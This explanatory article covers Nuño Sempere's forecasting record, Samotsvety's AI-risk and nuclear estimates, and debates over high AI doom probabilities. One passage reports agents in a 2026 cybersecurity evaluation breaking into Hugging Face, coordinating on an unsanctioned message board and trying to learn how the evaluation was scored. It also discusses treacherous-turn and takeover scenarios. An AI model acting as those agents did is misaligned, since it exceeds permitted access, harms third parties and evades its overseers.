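# Nuño Sempere's forecasting practice and his skepticism about AI existential risk estimates

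## Tournament forecasting and the first AI risk numbers, 2020 to early 2023

Nuño Sempere is a Spanish forecaster who estimates the probability of events such as wars, epidemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence. He writes the Forecasting Newsletter and the blog "Measure is unceasing", worked as a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety. He now leads foresight at Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes. Sempere thinks AI could be catastrophic and in 2023 put the chance of "doom" at about 10%, but he has argued that estimates of 70 or 80% and above are probably wrong. His argument relies on his forecasting experience, which came mostly from questions that were resolved within a year.

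Sempere practices judgmental forecasting, in which people, rather than statistical models, give probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Websites such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus post the questions, collect the forecasts and rank the forecasters. The best performers in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, or at the company Good Judgment, are called superforecasters.

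### Scoring and pooling

The usual yardstick is the Brier score. For a forecast f and an outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(f − o)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% the day before rain scores 0.09, and 0.49 if the day stays dry; someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. There is a second version, which Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) uses, that adds the squared error on "no rain" to the squared error on "rain". It doubles every figure, so a bare Brier score means little until one knows which version produced it.

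Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes p and reports f expects to score p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, say the Brier score's main virtue is that it is "strictly proper", meaning that nobody can improve their expected score by lying. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible-looking rule that isn't strictly proper, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a person who believes 80% should report 100%, because the expected reward keeps rising with the reported number.

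Groups also need a way to turn several forecasts into one. Samotsvety's default is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability pᵢ becomes odds oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and then

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

Averaging the log odds of two experts at 1% and 10% gives 3.2%, while a plain average gives 5.5%. Averaging log odds gives a very confident forecast more influence, which helps only if the confidence rests on knowledge. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, which is clearly right in at least one situation, when exactly one of the two experts has the correct probability and the person combining the forecasts has no idea which.

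### Samotsvety's record, and the rule behind it

Samotsvety, named after a Soviet band, began when Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland entered a tournament as a team on Foretell, a platform set up by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and later renamed INFER. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a University of Maryland laboratory ran the platform with the software firm Cultivate Labs to give US policymakers early warning on technology and geopolitics. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reasoning. The platform is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

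INFER ranked people by how much their Brier scores beat the crowd's, with more negative numbers being better. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that the team came first in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and first again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters". The team totals are safer to cite than the page's individual placings, which are inconsistent (the three founders finished fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, yet Lifland's entry has him first in both seasons). On Good Judgment Open, Sempere scored 0.206, against a median of 0.29 on the same questions.

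These are strong results, though the size of the lead is hard to interpret. Samotsvety quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who called the team "around twice as good as the next-best team". By total points, the ratio was nearly four in 2021 and nearly fifteen in 2020. A team that answers more questions collects more points, so the margin reflects both accuracy and the number of questions answered.

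In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and fellow forecaster Alex Lawsen examined the incentives on Good Judgment Open, Foretell and Metaculus and found that many of them rewarded something other than accurate probabilities. They showed that when a platform sums relative scores, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the crowd's average than by skipping it. When a platform gives prizes only to the top few, forecasters can improve their chances of winning by gambling instead of reporting their true probabilities. In their simulation of a five-question tournament with 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time after distorting two answers.

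Their main result concerns the scoring rule on the platforms that Cultivate Labs built, Foretell included. These sites average a forecaster's daily Brier score over the life of the question, and the flaw appears when a question can end early. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks; if it does not happen then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. The forecaster reports x for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes at once and those two weeks make up the whole score, (1 − x)². If it does not, they make up only 2 weeks of 52. The expected score is therefore

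0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²

which is lowest at x = 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%, and the gain is large: an expected score of about 0.026, against 0.081 for the honest answer. Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme case, in which a 1% belief turns into a report of 99.86%. That figure contains a slip, and their own formula yields about 88%, but the incentive is still absurd.

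Sempere and Lawsen point to a possible example on Good Judgment Open, where the crowd's initial probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 was far too high, as the flawed rule would encourage. They doubt that the forecasters did it on purpose. They also quote Yagudin, who remarked under a Foretell question about antitrust suits that a "yes" would bring him a lot of points, while a "no" could only arrive years later, when he would probably no longer care. In a footnote, they acknowledge that one of them is on a team with Yagudin but does not share "that amoral maximizing perspective to such an extent".

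Samotsvety earned its record under a rule that one of its founders had shown to be defective. The defect matters less than it may seem, because every rival played under the same rule, and Sempere and Lawsen judged that an unfair edge of 10 to 20% would not have changed the winner of Tetlock's original tournament. The record is not evidence of how well the group forecasts questions that take longer than a year to resolve, since nearly all of it comes from events that settled within a year.

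### Ukraine and the nuclear estimates

The group's best-known success was forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sempere, in *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, recalls that he and Yagudin saw it coming about two weeks ahead and made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes an apology from the operator of Insight Prediction, one of the sites that took such bets, whose invasion market still stood at only 78% on the eve of the war. Samotsvety's track-record page attributes the team's high rank on that site to "one (1) large bet". This is the right way to present it, because the forecast was good and backed by real money but was only a single case. Sempere mostly recalls being disappointed that the warning had not helped more people to get out.

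Two weeks into the war the group tried something harder. Between 6 and 10 March, eight forecasters, five of them from Samotsvety, estimated the risk that a nuclear explosion would kill a given Londoner within a month. As Samotsvety (2022) explained, most of the work lay in breaking the question into steps:

- a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO: 0.067%
- London hit, given such an exchange: 18%
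- an informed resident unable to leave beforehand: 25%
- death, given all of that: 78%

The product is about 24 in a million (24 "micromorts"), or about ten hours of lost life expectancy. The group advised against leaving the city.

Sempere published his own calculation for the first step. Russia had possessed deployable nuclear weapons since 1953, by his dating, and had never used one in war. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Forecasters use it when the base rate (the past frequency of events of a given kind) would otherwise be zero. Here it gave 1/71 for the year, or about 0.12% a month. Sempere then halved that by judgment alone, because the rule tends to overestimate, and landed close to the group's figure.

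The estimate of 24 micromorts had two immediately apparent weaknesses. First, it left out the highest and lowest forecasts. The same pooling method gave 3.1 with those included, so one person's near-certainty of safety could cut the result to about an eighth. Second, the nuclear specialist Peter Scoblic, of the think tank New America, arrived at a risk some ten times higher. He objected that nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no base rate to adjust. He also objected that the forecasters had taken a confident position on whether escalation can be controlled, which strategists have disputed since the start of the Cold War. His probability of a nuclear exchange was only about 50% higher than the group's, but he put the chance that London would then be hit at 65%, compared with 18% for the group and 5% for Sempere personally. Samotsvety replied that much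 of the overall gap came from pessimism about evacuation and from a poor way of averaging earlier estimates. That answers part of his objection, but there are still no data on escalation.

In October 2022, as Russia's position worsened, the group put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Samotsvety (2022) lists all seven individual forecasts: 0.5%, 11%, 11%, 11%, 20%, 38% and 42%. Pooling the odds without the lowest and highest forecasts gives 16.4%, while including all seven gives 12.3%. The group corrected an aggregation error the day after publication and noted the correction at the top of the post. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but this tells us very little about whether 16% was right, because a forecast of 16% already implies that use is unlikely.

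### The AI forecasts of September 2022

The group took up AI over several weekly meetings, in which its members read and discussed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Lifland expected a lot of skepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. A reader then asked for the group's numbers, and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately sent in three questions. Lifland surveyed the group, including himself, and Samotsvety published the results in September.

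Eleven people answered. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and combined the other nine using the geometric mean of odds. He also calculated a figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, to see whether membership of the movement was influencing the answers.

| Question | All 11 | The five | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
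| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% and 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% and 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% and 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% and 80% |

The rows use different definitions. The takeover question covers AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend and seize control. It excludes worlds in which another disaster strikes before the arrival of what Carlsmith calls "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. The other three questions come from the FTX Foundation, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its effects, as a transformation about as profound as the one that would follow if cheap AI could fully replace human labor. They do not exclude worlds with earlier disasters. The 38% covers not only takeover but any existential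 catastrophe that AI might cause, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

The group's 38% estimate of doom is conditional on AGI by 2070, though some people quote it without that condition. The unconditional figure is 38% multiplied by the chance of AGI by 2070. The group did not publish that chance, but it has to lie between the group's estimates of 32% for AGI within twenty years and 73% for AGI by 2100, which puts the unconditional figure between 12% and 28%. The group's 25% estimate for takeover falls within that range, so the two headline numbers are at least compatible.

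The spread deserves more attention than the averages. Forecasters who had read the same report and discussed it together gave takeover estimates from 3% to 91.5%, a difference of about 350 times in odds. Putting the two trimmed outliers back moves the pooled takeover figure only from 25% to about 27%, and the catastrophe figure from 38% to about 42%, because the extremes roughly cancel. They did not cancel in the nuclear estimate. Still, the pooled takeover figure averages incompatible views of the world, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement with some noise in it.

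The five forecasters' estimates were about two fifths lower on both risk questions, as one would expect if EA membership had pushed the others upward. But if Lifland trimmed this subgroup in the same way, each of its figures rests on three forecasts. If all three had put takeover at 14% and one moved to 40%, the pooled figure would rise to 21%, closing half the gap. By then, the five were also no longer outsiders. They had taken part in the same discussions, and several had become more involved in EA since joining. Their answers on AGI by 2100 were slightly higher than the full group's, so their lower risk estimates did not simply reflect lower expectations of AI. The comparison gives a reason to suspect a selection effect, a distortion caused by who was in the group, but it is far too small to show how big the effect was.

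Lifland published the numbers without reasons because the forecasters had no time to write them up. He had explained his own 35% estimate for takeover elsewhere, but there is no reasoning to check for the other ten. Sempere was one of the eleven, but the post does not give individual answers, and none of the figures in the table is his. A critic like Scoblic could go through the nuclear forecasts and say which step looked wrong, but these numbers were published without any steps to examine.

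### The timelines of January 2023

Four months later, the research institute Epoch asked the group for new estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the results on 24 January in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Eight people forecast this time, and the update lists each person's figures under a code number. On average, they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They put the chance at 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041, though individual dates for 50% ranged from 2034 to 2060.

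The group now used a different definition of AGI, under which it arrives with the first system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. In this test, the judges try in earnest to identify the machine. A commenter objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, or that an AI might pass the test and change very little. Yagudin replied that the forecasters had instructions to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore its edge cases. This avoided some pedantry but left a question that nobody can settle cleanly.

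The group described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower". In September it had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042; now it gave 50% by 2041. Part of the shift may come from the new definition. The forecasters attributed it to having had more time to think, including about how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they encountered, and to a move away from base-rate methods such as Laplace's rule toward picturing AI progress year by year. They had also spent a good deal of time using the newest systems. They again cautioned that their track record rested mostly on questions that resolve within twelve months.

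As of December 2026, only the earliest of these dates, the 10% point, has passed. It can't count for or against anyone, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, and the "spirit" of the definition leaves room to argue about whether current systems already qualify. The 31% forecast for 2030 has four years left to run. The group's shift toward earlier dates between September and January can be judged a little sooner, and the pace of AI progress since then supports it.

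## The 2023 case against very high estimates of AI doom

On 23 January 2023, a day before Samotsvety's new timelines came out, Nuño Sempere posted *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* to explain why estimates like "80% doom by 2070" made him uneasy. He considered existential risk from AGI important but objected to people who treated catastrophe as almost certain.

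Sempere listed the post's weaknesses. He noted that putting a gut feeling into words can become a way of rationalizing it, and that he had mixed contested claims with obvious ones. He was also responding largely to ideas he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 in the circle around the forum LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he acknowledged that perhaps nobody still held them. In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, posted on the discussion site The Motte, he invited readers to tell him he was "the crazy one".

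The longest reply on the Effective Altruism Forum came from someone who worked in research communications at MIRI, where many researchers expect AI to end in disaster. The commenter was evidently Rob Bensinger, since the reply defines general intelligence in the same words as MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which Bensinger cites as his own in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023).

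### How many things have to go wrong

A conjunctive risk occurs only if several things all happen, while a disjunctive risk can occur in any of several ways. In a report that Samotsvety read before making its 2022 forecasts, Joe Carlsmith treated AI catastrophe as a chain of six steps and multiplied their conditional probabilities. He first estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. MIRI's Nate Soares objected that this method biases the estimate downward.

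Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low a total. In an invented example, six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 80% each to only 26%, so someone who is reluctant to go above 80% on any step can't reach a high total, whatever the evidence. The total also comes out too low if the estimator forgets that the early steps, once they have happened, make the later ones more likely, or leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

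Sempere accepted that the method might be biased, but low answers might also reflect a risk that really is conjunctive. An AI causing a great catastrophe and that catastrophe killing everyone look like separate steps. He wanted to give some probability to each explanation, and leaned toward the conjunctive one. He felt that people in his social circle expected him to treat Soares's post as having settled the matter.

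Soares had in effect reversed the chain by arguing that survival requires many things to go right. There has to be a safe way to deploy AGI, a leading organization has to know and accept it, that organization needs enough time, and governments must not get in the way. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met (again an invented figure), the chance of survival would be 24% and the chance of doom 76%. This kind of calculation favors whichever outcome is treated as the default.

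One commenter complained that Soares had stated these requirements without arguing for them. Soares had pointed to the US government's handling of COVID, for example, but the commenter expected the Department of Defense, which they thought much more competent, to deal with threats from AGI. Another commenter noted that an AI with many ways to seize power also has many ways to fail. Takeover plans that need the same laboratory equipment or power supply can all fail for the same reason, so having more of them raises the risk less than it seems to.

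Bensinger conceded most of the point about method. He found Soares's arguments compelling, but he thought "debunked" was too strong a word and that nobody should assume in advance that the risk is conjunctive or disjunctive. Sempere was therefore right not to make that assumption. It is still an open question whether doom or survival requires more conditions to hold, and Sempere only leaned toward the view that the risk is conjunctive.

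### Old concepts and new systems

Sempere also distrusted the concepts used in the chains. The arguments he had absorbed were about something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis and picks the best action, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb. He thought imagining such systems helped identify what could go wrong but did not show that it would. Deep learning, in which engineers train a large network on data instead of writing out its reasoning, produces a different kind of system, and he was unsure which of the old worries still applied.

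His example of an argument that looks sound but relies on weak concepts was the land value tax. In theory the tax distorts nothing, because the supply of land is fixed. In practice somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings, and that can introduce inefficiency. Another commenter described a similar mistake in the AI debate. Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. This shows at most that a hostile AI is possible, but the commenter's impression was that somewhere between 20% and 80% of effective altruists took it to show that one was likely.

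Bensinger replied that deep learning makes doom more likely, because it is an opaque and indirect way of building a mind and gives engineers little control over what goes on inside. Sempere asked what he was comparing it with. A deep learning system tends to do the kinds of things its training rewarded, which seemed safer to him than an AI pursuing a hand-written goal that nobody knew how to write properly. He added that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 seemed far safer than a self-improving AI of equal ability. Bensinger answered that GPT-3 was not an AGI, and that the fair comparison was between an AGI built by deep learning and one built the older way. Bensinger was right about the comparison, but neither of them had any evidence about such an AGI, which was why Sempere was uncertain.

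Sempere listed five traits that might not appear by default in near-term AI systems: alien values, a desire for world domination, convergence to a single utility function (a fixed measure of what to maximize), very competent strategizing, and self-improvement. Under strategizing he included the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Two of the five traits seem more likely in 2026 than they did in 2023.

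In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents strategized on a scale that Sempere, in his list, had treated as doubtful for near-term systems. But their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from seeking world domination, and the episode does not amount to a treacherous turn.

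The evidence on self-improvement is more direct. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Even so, AI now helps to build better AI, so self-improvement no longer belongs on a list of things that near-term systems may lack.

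### What holds in the limit

Sempere agreed that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce one. But he doubted that this helped much in predicting the next few decades, since long-run dangers may show up earlier in limited and less harmful forms. He also thought AI might pass some agreed test for AGI and still change the world only about as much as the industrial revolution did, with people adapting as they had to electricity and the internet. A commenter quoted the researcher Katja Grace on a related habit of thought, in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense".

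Bensinger saw harmless early systems as a reason to expect danger later. He wrote that people had made the same mistake in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, when they inferred from weak AI that future AI was nothing to worry about. In his view, extra years help only if somebody uses them to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. When another commenter proposed a worldwide moratorium, Bensinger guessed that a ten-year delay might be easier to achieve than alignment but would solve nothing by itself.

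This objection succeeds against anyone who takes tame early systems as evidence that doom will never come. It is weaker against estimates of doom by a specific date, because a delay in the danger until after 2070 makes "doom by 2070" less likely even if the eventual risk stays the same.

Bensinger also rejected the comparison with the industrial revolution, arguing that science and reasoning are not like a steam engine. His alternative, set out in MIRI's essay, is that an AGI capable of science would probably outperform humans by a wide margin immediately or very soon. His precedent was the Go program AlphaGo, which went from losing to weak professionals to beating the best within about a year. One critic in the thread answered that Bensinger's very high estimate depended on a sudden jump in ability, which many people who work on AI safety do not expect. The doubling in the pace of improvement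 that METR found is faster than comfortable adaptation would suggest, but it is not an overnight leap, and it doesn't rule one out later.

### The counter-case that nobody builds

Sempere gave the most weight to the argument that people who are unconvinced by the case for AI risk tend to leave the discussion. A small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AGI will be dangerous, and no comparable community has spent years arguing the opposite. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million usually moves on to something else instead of becoming a full-time critic. The people who leave may include neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists, whose objections would have been the most useful.

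Sempere quoted an informal discussion among Samotsvety members in which one member compared this with Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists, so a newcomer who reads both sides finds that the apologists have an answer to everything. The same member pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, had also built up many ready rebuttals to creationists. A lopsided debate therefore makes winning weaker evidence of being right, but it does not show that the larger side is wrong.

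One commenter restated the problem in units of evidence. A skeptic with 20 units concedes when the community responds with 50. The skeptics might have 100 units if they pooled everything they knew, but they argue one at a time, so each of them loses.

Bensinger thought the effect was minor, and gave several reasons:

- Effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do.
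- The debate is old, and uneven effort matters less when people are digging for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.
- Machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on existential risk, and their incentives run toward calling AI safe.
- MIRI itself began with the aim of speeding up AGI and changed its mind, which did not help it with its first big donor.

He had also published a list of reasons for optimism in 2018. Sempere remarked that nobody was on the payroll of a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute".

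Sempere did not accuse anyone of bad faith, which is the charge that the point about MIRI's history answers well. He said that the selection could be explained without a conspiracy, just as the large number of medieval proofs of God can. The age of the debate is a stronger reply. It works for general arguments about intelligence and goals, which people had discussed for two decades, but less well for arguments about systems that had existed for only a few years. By Sempere's first argument, the old concepts may not apply to those systems, and few of the possible arguments about them had yet been made.

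Some counterarguments exist. *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom* argues that an AGI will probably be flawed, especially at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. It also concedes that training might well cover many of the necessary skills, including strategic planning and persuasion. Another commenter recommended the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who had studied the problem closely and put doom at about 5%. These are individual efforts, though, and Sempere described an imbalance in years of paid work.

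A selection effect justifies discounting an estimate but doesn't determine how large the discount should be. An estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the missing counterarguments would halve those odds, the estimate falls to 67%, and if they would cut them tenfold, it falls to 29%. Reaching 10% would require cutting the odds by a factor of 36. Sempere gave no way to choose among these discounts, and doing so would have been hard because nobody had written down the missing counterarguments.

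Bensinger warned that such discounting could make it impossible for anyone to argue for a high estimate, because many arguments for doom would look like filtered evidence, while a balanced list would make the author's high estimate look insincere. Sempere replied that strong evidence, such as an experiment or a proof, would still move him, though weak or fuzzy arguments would move him much less. He added that he could test new systems himself or rely on people he trusted independently.

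### Workshops and camps

His remaining argument drew on his experience at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organized until 2019. He was "a bit freaked out" by how far the camp separated participants from their ordinary lives. He argued that such isolation makes people more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. He saw a similar sign in how people tended to raise their estimates of AI risk after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area.

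He also quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that the workshops aimed to impress people, with a usually deliberate and hidden purpose of making them afraid of AI risk and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. Sempere added that ESPR had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to fix these problems. He said his conclusion was personal and might not generalize.

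Bensinger attended CFAR workshops in 2013 and 2018, and neither seemed dishonest to him. But he had heard conflicting stories, and he found the co-founder's account unfortunately realistic. He thought social pressure in the wider world was stronger in the opposite direction, against taking AI risk seriously, because an AI uprising sounds like science fiction. Another commenter found CFAR useful and blamed its faults on amateurish management.

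The testimony comes from two insiders, and other participants remember things differently. If it is accurate, it is a reason to give less weight to the number of people in that circle who believe in doom. It doesn't affect whether their arguments are correct, but Sempere, who wrote of "updating on virtue", sometimes gave the testimony more weight than this.

### From doubts to a probability

Sempere proposed a way to turn such doubts into numbers, by separating what a model implies from what a person should believe once they allow that the model may be wrong:

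P = w × (the model's probability) + (1 − w) × (the probability if the model is wrong)

Here w is how much you trust the model. To use invented numbers, if the model gives 80%, you trust it half, and your estimate would otherwise be 5%, the result is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. Modest doubt about the concepts can therefore bring a very high estimate below even odds.

The result depends heavily on the 5%, however. Sempere also wrote that unknown unknowns should pull a high estimate toward 50%, and using 50% instead of 5% gives 65%. The formula also doesn't easily produce his own figure of 10%. To get there from a model's 80%, with 5% as the fallback, you would have to trust the model only one time in fifteen. He must have started from something lower than 80%, or given much weight to his gut feeling, which he said he wanted to do.

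Sempere himself put the chance that advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 40%, and the chance of doom at about 10%. These estimates imply a 25% chance of doom given such AI, assuming that both run to 2070 and that all the risk of doom comes from such AI. He stated neither assumption. This is lower than Samotsvety's pooled estimate of 38%, which is conditional on AGI, defined differently.

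The 40% estimate matters more to the argument than the post suggests. Someone who accepts it cannot put doom by 2070 above 40%, even if such AI would certainly kill everyone. That is enough to rule out the 80% view without appealing to selection effects or doubts about concepts. The estimate was also low compared with his own group's forecasts. All eight forecasters had just given even odds of AGI by 2060 or earlier, though under a different definition.

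Bensinger objected most sharply to Sempere's claim that estimates of a 70 or 80% or higher chance of doom within our lifetimes are "probably just incorrect". He argued that to say this, Sempere had to think it very unlikely that anyone else had enough evidence for such an estimate, not just lack that evidence himself. I think this objection is fair. Sempere gave good reasons for not adopting 80% on somebody else's word, and he had met a person at a social event who put doom at 96% and was poorly calibrated on a test of general forecasting. But these reasons give less support to the claim that a careful person who has studied the question is probably wrong.

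Other readers criticized the post from the opposite side. One who works at the careers organization 80,000 Hours said that many moderate estimates, around 5%, already included a discount for the worries Sempere had described. Another asked why 5%, and not 0.1% or one in a million, and suspected that people used 5% to mean "can't rule it out". The post doesn't answer this, and his 10% is open to the same question. But very low estimates need support too. If the chance that such AI is feasible is 40%, as he estimated, then a 0.1% overall risk would mean that about 399 in every 400 worlds with such AI avoid disaster, a confident claim about systems nobody had yet built.

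By 2026, the 80% estimate was a minority view even among people who work on these dangers. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and only nine of the 59 said 70% or more. These people are in the field because they take the risk seriously, so Sempere's argument about selection applies to their median too. The people invited also came disproportionately from one part of the field, and some of the most pessimistic people may have been left out.

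The same respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. Sempere's 40% by 2070 looks much too low by comparison. His figures imply a 25% chance of doom if such AI arrives by 2070. If its arrival by then were certain and that 25% did not change, his estimate of doom would rise from 10% to 25%, the same as the survey's median. He has not endorsed this calculation, and the definitions differ, but it shows how much of his disagreement with the pessimists in 2023 came from expecting AI to arrive later.

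Sempere thought the gap between his estimate and a higher one made little practical difference. With an estimate of 10%, he would worry slightly more about other risks, including unknown ones, and look more favorably on measures such as bunkers that protect against many kinds of disaster. He preferred trying to get humanity safely through the century to single-minded alarm about AGI. One commenter thought he underrated the difference, since lowering the estimate from 90% to 10% could change how much it matters to prevent catastrophes that would set civilization back without ending it.

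## The limits of forecasting AI, and criticism of effective altruism, 2023 to 2024

In January 2023 Nuño Sempere questioned other people's estimates of AI doom, and in November he raised similar doubts about his own field. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), which he wrote with early input from Misha Yagudin, explains why judgmental forecasting works poorly for AI. The first hurdle is the lack of feedback. Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing how they turn out and adjusting, which they can't do with a question about 2070. Habits learned on short-term questions may even do harm. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next six months but possibly bad for the next thirty years.

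### Being right about rare events

Sempere gave the example of a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other great catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year, which is correct, and another says 0%. Brier scores square the error, so the first loses 0.0004 in every quiet year and the second loses nothing. The worse forecaster therefore leads until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the totals are:

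- the 2% forecaster: 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.98
- the 0% forecaster: 49 × 0² + 1² = 1.00

Sempere wrote that the 2% forecaster would have the poorer record at that point. This is true until the day of the catastrophe, but afterwards the 2% forecaster leads by 0.02. Ordinary luck on other questions would outweigh such a small lead after half a century. Such a world also has a 36% chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe, in which case the 0% forecaster is never proved wrong.

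### Vague, detached and late

Another difficulty is wording. Yagudin knew of at least five attempts to define "human-level AGI" precisely enough for a forecasting question. Even computing power per dollar can be hard to measure. Sempere gave the example of Inflection, a startup that raised $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid $1 billion back to them for chips and data centers, which makes it hard to say what a dollar bought. Forecasters can ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work, and a phrase like "disempowering humanity" remains ambiguous even then.

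He also thought that most AI forecasting questions had little to do with anybody's decisions. The first few in Metaculus' AI tournament included how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of US GDP would come from software and information services. A funder would benefit more from knowing whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, but that is harder to turn into a precise question.

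The questions people care about most resolve too late to be useful, which distorts forecasters' incentives. Someone asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth does best to answer no, because a reward would be worth little in a world where the answer is yes. A high forecast of disaster may also prompt people to prevent it, which makes the forecast look wrong. Sempere was disappointed that some pessimists had so few firm views about the near term that they would not bet on it. The debates MIRI published in late 2021 had not led to a string of $100,000 bets.

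Sempere worried most that the list of hypotheses was incomplete. Bayesian reasoning shifts probability among hypotheses as evidence arrives, but it can't shift probability toward one that nobody has thought of. He suspected that AI posed this problem, since most observers, including MIRI, had failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still didn't want to abandon probabilities, because scenario planning, the obvious substitute, might rely even more on the assumption that planners know roughly what is coming.

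### Which forecasters one asks

The choice of forecasters also matters. Sempere noted that Samotsvety expected more from AI than the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, led 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and written argument. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also paid for persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

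The median superforecaster put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared this figure with Samotsvety's earlier estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100. The odds differ by a factor of about fifteen. The questions are different, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but this probably does not explain so large a gap.

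The superforecasters' and Samotsvety's risk estimates differed partly because the groups disagreed about when AGI would come. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, whereas Samotsvety had given 32% within twenty years on an almost identical definition. The groups also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be. When asked to assume that advanced AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction, but four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%. Samotsvety put existential catastrophe, a broader outcome, at 38% on a similar assumption.

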